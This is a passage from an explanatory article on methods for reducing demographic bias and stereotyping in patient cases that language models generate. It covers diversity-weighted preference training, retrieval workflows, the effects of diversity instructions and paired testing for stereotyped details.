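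In one test, models generated random people, each with a first name, a birthplace and an occupation. The original Llama 3.1 8B model named more than 10% of them Astrid. The new method produced up to 45.6% more variety in these attributes than standard preference training and spread the most frequent names much more evenly.

This method favours whatever is rare in the model's cases, regardless of the real proportions. If it were applied to the sex of arthritis patients as it was to names, it would favour men while they were the rarer sex in those cases, pushing the share of women towards 50%. That would suit a teacher who wants equal exposure to both sexes, but not a researcher who wants a realistic population.

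Slocum and colleagues changed the training objective instead, giving variety its own setting, called v here, separate from β. For two responses, the result is

new odds = (reference odds)^(β/v) × (raters' odds)^(1/v)

where the raters' odds are the share who prefer the first response divided by the share who prefer the second. When v equals β, this is standard preference training. When v is 1, the raters' odds keep their original size. If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses that the reference model gives equally often, the trained model gives it 80% of the time, instead of almost every time.

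These proportions reflect the raters' preferences rather than the makeup of the patient population. Suppose the reference model has learned that 66% of arthritis patients are women, and raters have no preference between cases about men and women. With β at 0.1 and v at 1, the formula gives odds of 1.94^0.1, or 52% women. Standard training would have kept the correct 66%. In practice, Slocum and colleagues got the best results with v between β and 1, because text quality fell when v was high.

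### Retrieval and checking

Another approach is to give the model outside information while it works. Xing and Gouliev built a workflow around DeepSeek V3 with two agents, model-driven programs that each handle part of a task. One searched the web and drafted a list of possible diagnoses. The other looked up similar cases in a database of patient descriptions with expert diagnoses, then combined the two sources. It was instructed to give the database a weight of 90%.

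The study reused Zack and colleagues' prevalence data to measure bias in case writing, but it tested the workflow only on diagnosis. The researchers gave it ten emergency cases, changed the patient's race and compared how highly it ranked the experts' top three diagnoses. The average difference between racial groups fell from 0.26 to 0.16, but the share of comparisons with a statistically significant difference rose from zero to 1.7% (one of 60).

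Plain DeepSeek V3 had shown no significant differences, so the workflow had little bias to remove. Xing and Gouliev also do not say whether they kept the ten test cases out of the database. If the database included them, the workflow could have copied the experts' lists, which would be the same for every race.

Retrieval would probably help less with writing cases than with diagnosis. It can correct a wrong estimate of prevalence, but GPT-4o gave the more likely answer nearly every time, even when its prompt included the right proportions. A second model could catch the exaggeration only by checking the whole set of cases at once, and a short program can count the patients more reliably than a language model.

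### Instructions that add demographics

A general instruction to be fair is simpler to use than any of these methods, but it doesn't specify a proportion. Telling GPT-4 to avoid bias did not correct the demographics of the patient cases it wrote.

Asking a model to pay attention to diversity can also make it add demographic details that were not in the question. In *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, Mardian and Liu (2026) gave 47 models multiple-choice medical questions and added one sentence asking for attention to diversity, equity and inclusion. The share of responses that introduced such details rose from 0.7% to 33.1%, with increases in all 47 models. An irrelevant instruction left the share at 0.7%. The diversity instruction typically produced 18 times as many additions as a neutral medical instruction of similar length.

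Most of the additions were harmless. About 91% were general statements about a population, such as a disease being more common in one group. Only 0.71% of responses attached an invented detail to the patient. In 2.4% of responses, the added demographics changed the chosen answer, almost always to a wrong one. One question described a 40-year-old woman with a swollen thyroid. Claude Sonnet 4.6 normally gave the correct diagnosis, but after the diversity instruction it referred to rates among "Black and Hispanic women" and chose a different disease.

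Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%. This 0.8-point drop is smaller than the 2.4%, so some of the changes must have replaced one wrong answer with another, or other answers must have improved. The rate of added demographics ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the instruction was worded.

The study did not test case writing, where the model has to invent a patient anyway, but it suggests that a diversity instruction works as a request to mention certain groups. In a set of cases, such an instruction could raise a group's share whether that share was too low or already too high.

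### Stereotypes in the rest of the case

In a set of patients that is exactly 66% women, the women and men can still have stereotyped symptoms, histories and descriptions. Supplying a patient's race could even increase the stereotyping. In the two Gemma models, stating that a patient is Black would activate a feature that also responds to cocaine use and gunshot wounds, which might make such details more likely in the patient's history.

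Patients within a group can also be too alike. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares two ways of simulating groups on about 190 survey questions. A model prompted to answer as a woman gave the same answer every time to nine of the questions, while a model fine-tuned on data from women did this for none. For liberals, the prompted model did this for 17 questions and the fine-tuned model for 6. A set of patients can therefore have the correct demographics even if all the women are alike and all the men are alike.

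None of the methods above corrects this automatically. Verbalized sampling may vary the histories, but it draws on the same learned associations. *Sample What You Say* rewards only the outcome that the program counts. Changing a model's internal activations can switch a patient's gender but does not make the rest of the case realistic.

A paired test would detect stereotyped details. The model writes each case twice from the same clinical facts, with only the sex or race changed, and a program counts differences in details such as smoking, drug use, occupation and how the patient describes pain. German researchers ran a similar test on their triage software. Among cases not specific to one sex, switching the recorded sex changed the recommendation in only three, all involving urinary complaints. Some differences between groups are real, so the results need to be checked against clinical data.

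The program that draws the demographics could also draw the patient's history, but the table it draws from would quickly get too large. Six age bands, two sexes and five racial groups make 60 rows. Adding three levels of smoking and ten types of occupation makes 1,800, and many of those rows would contain few or no patients in a typical study. Using real records avoids this table, if the hospital can protect patients' privacy. The model still writes the text, so someone has to read the finished cases for differences in tone, such as whether a patient "reports" pain or "complains" of it.
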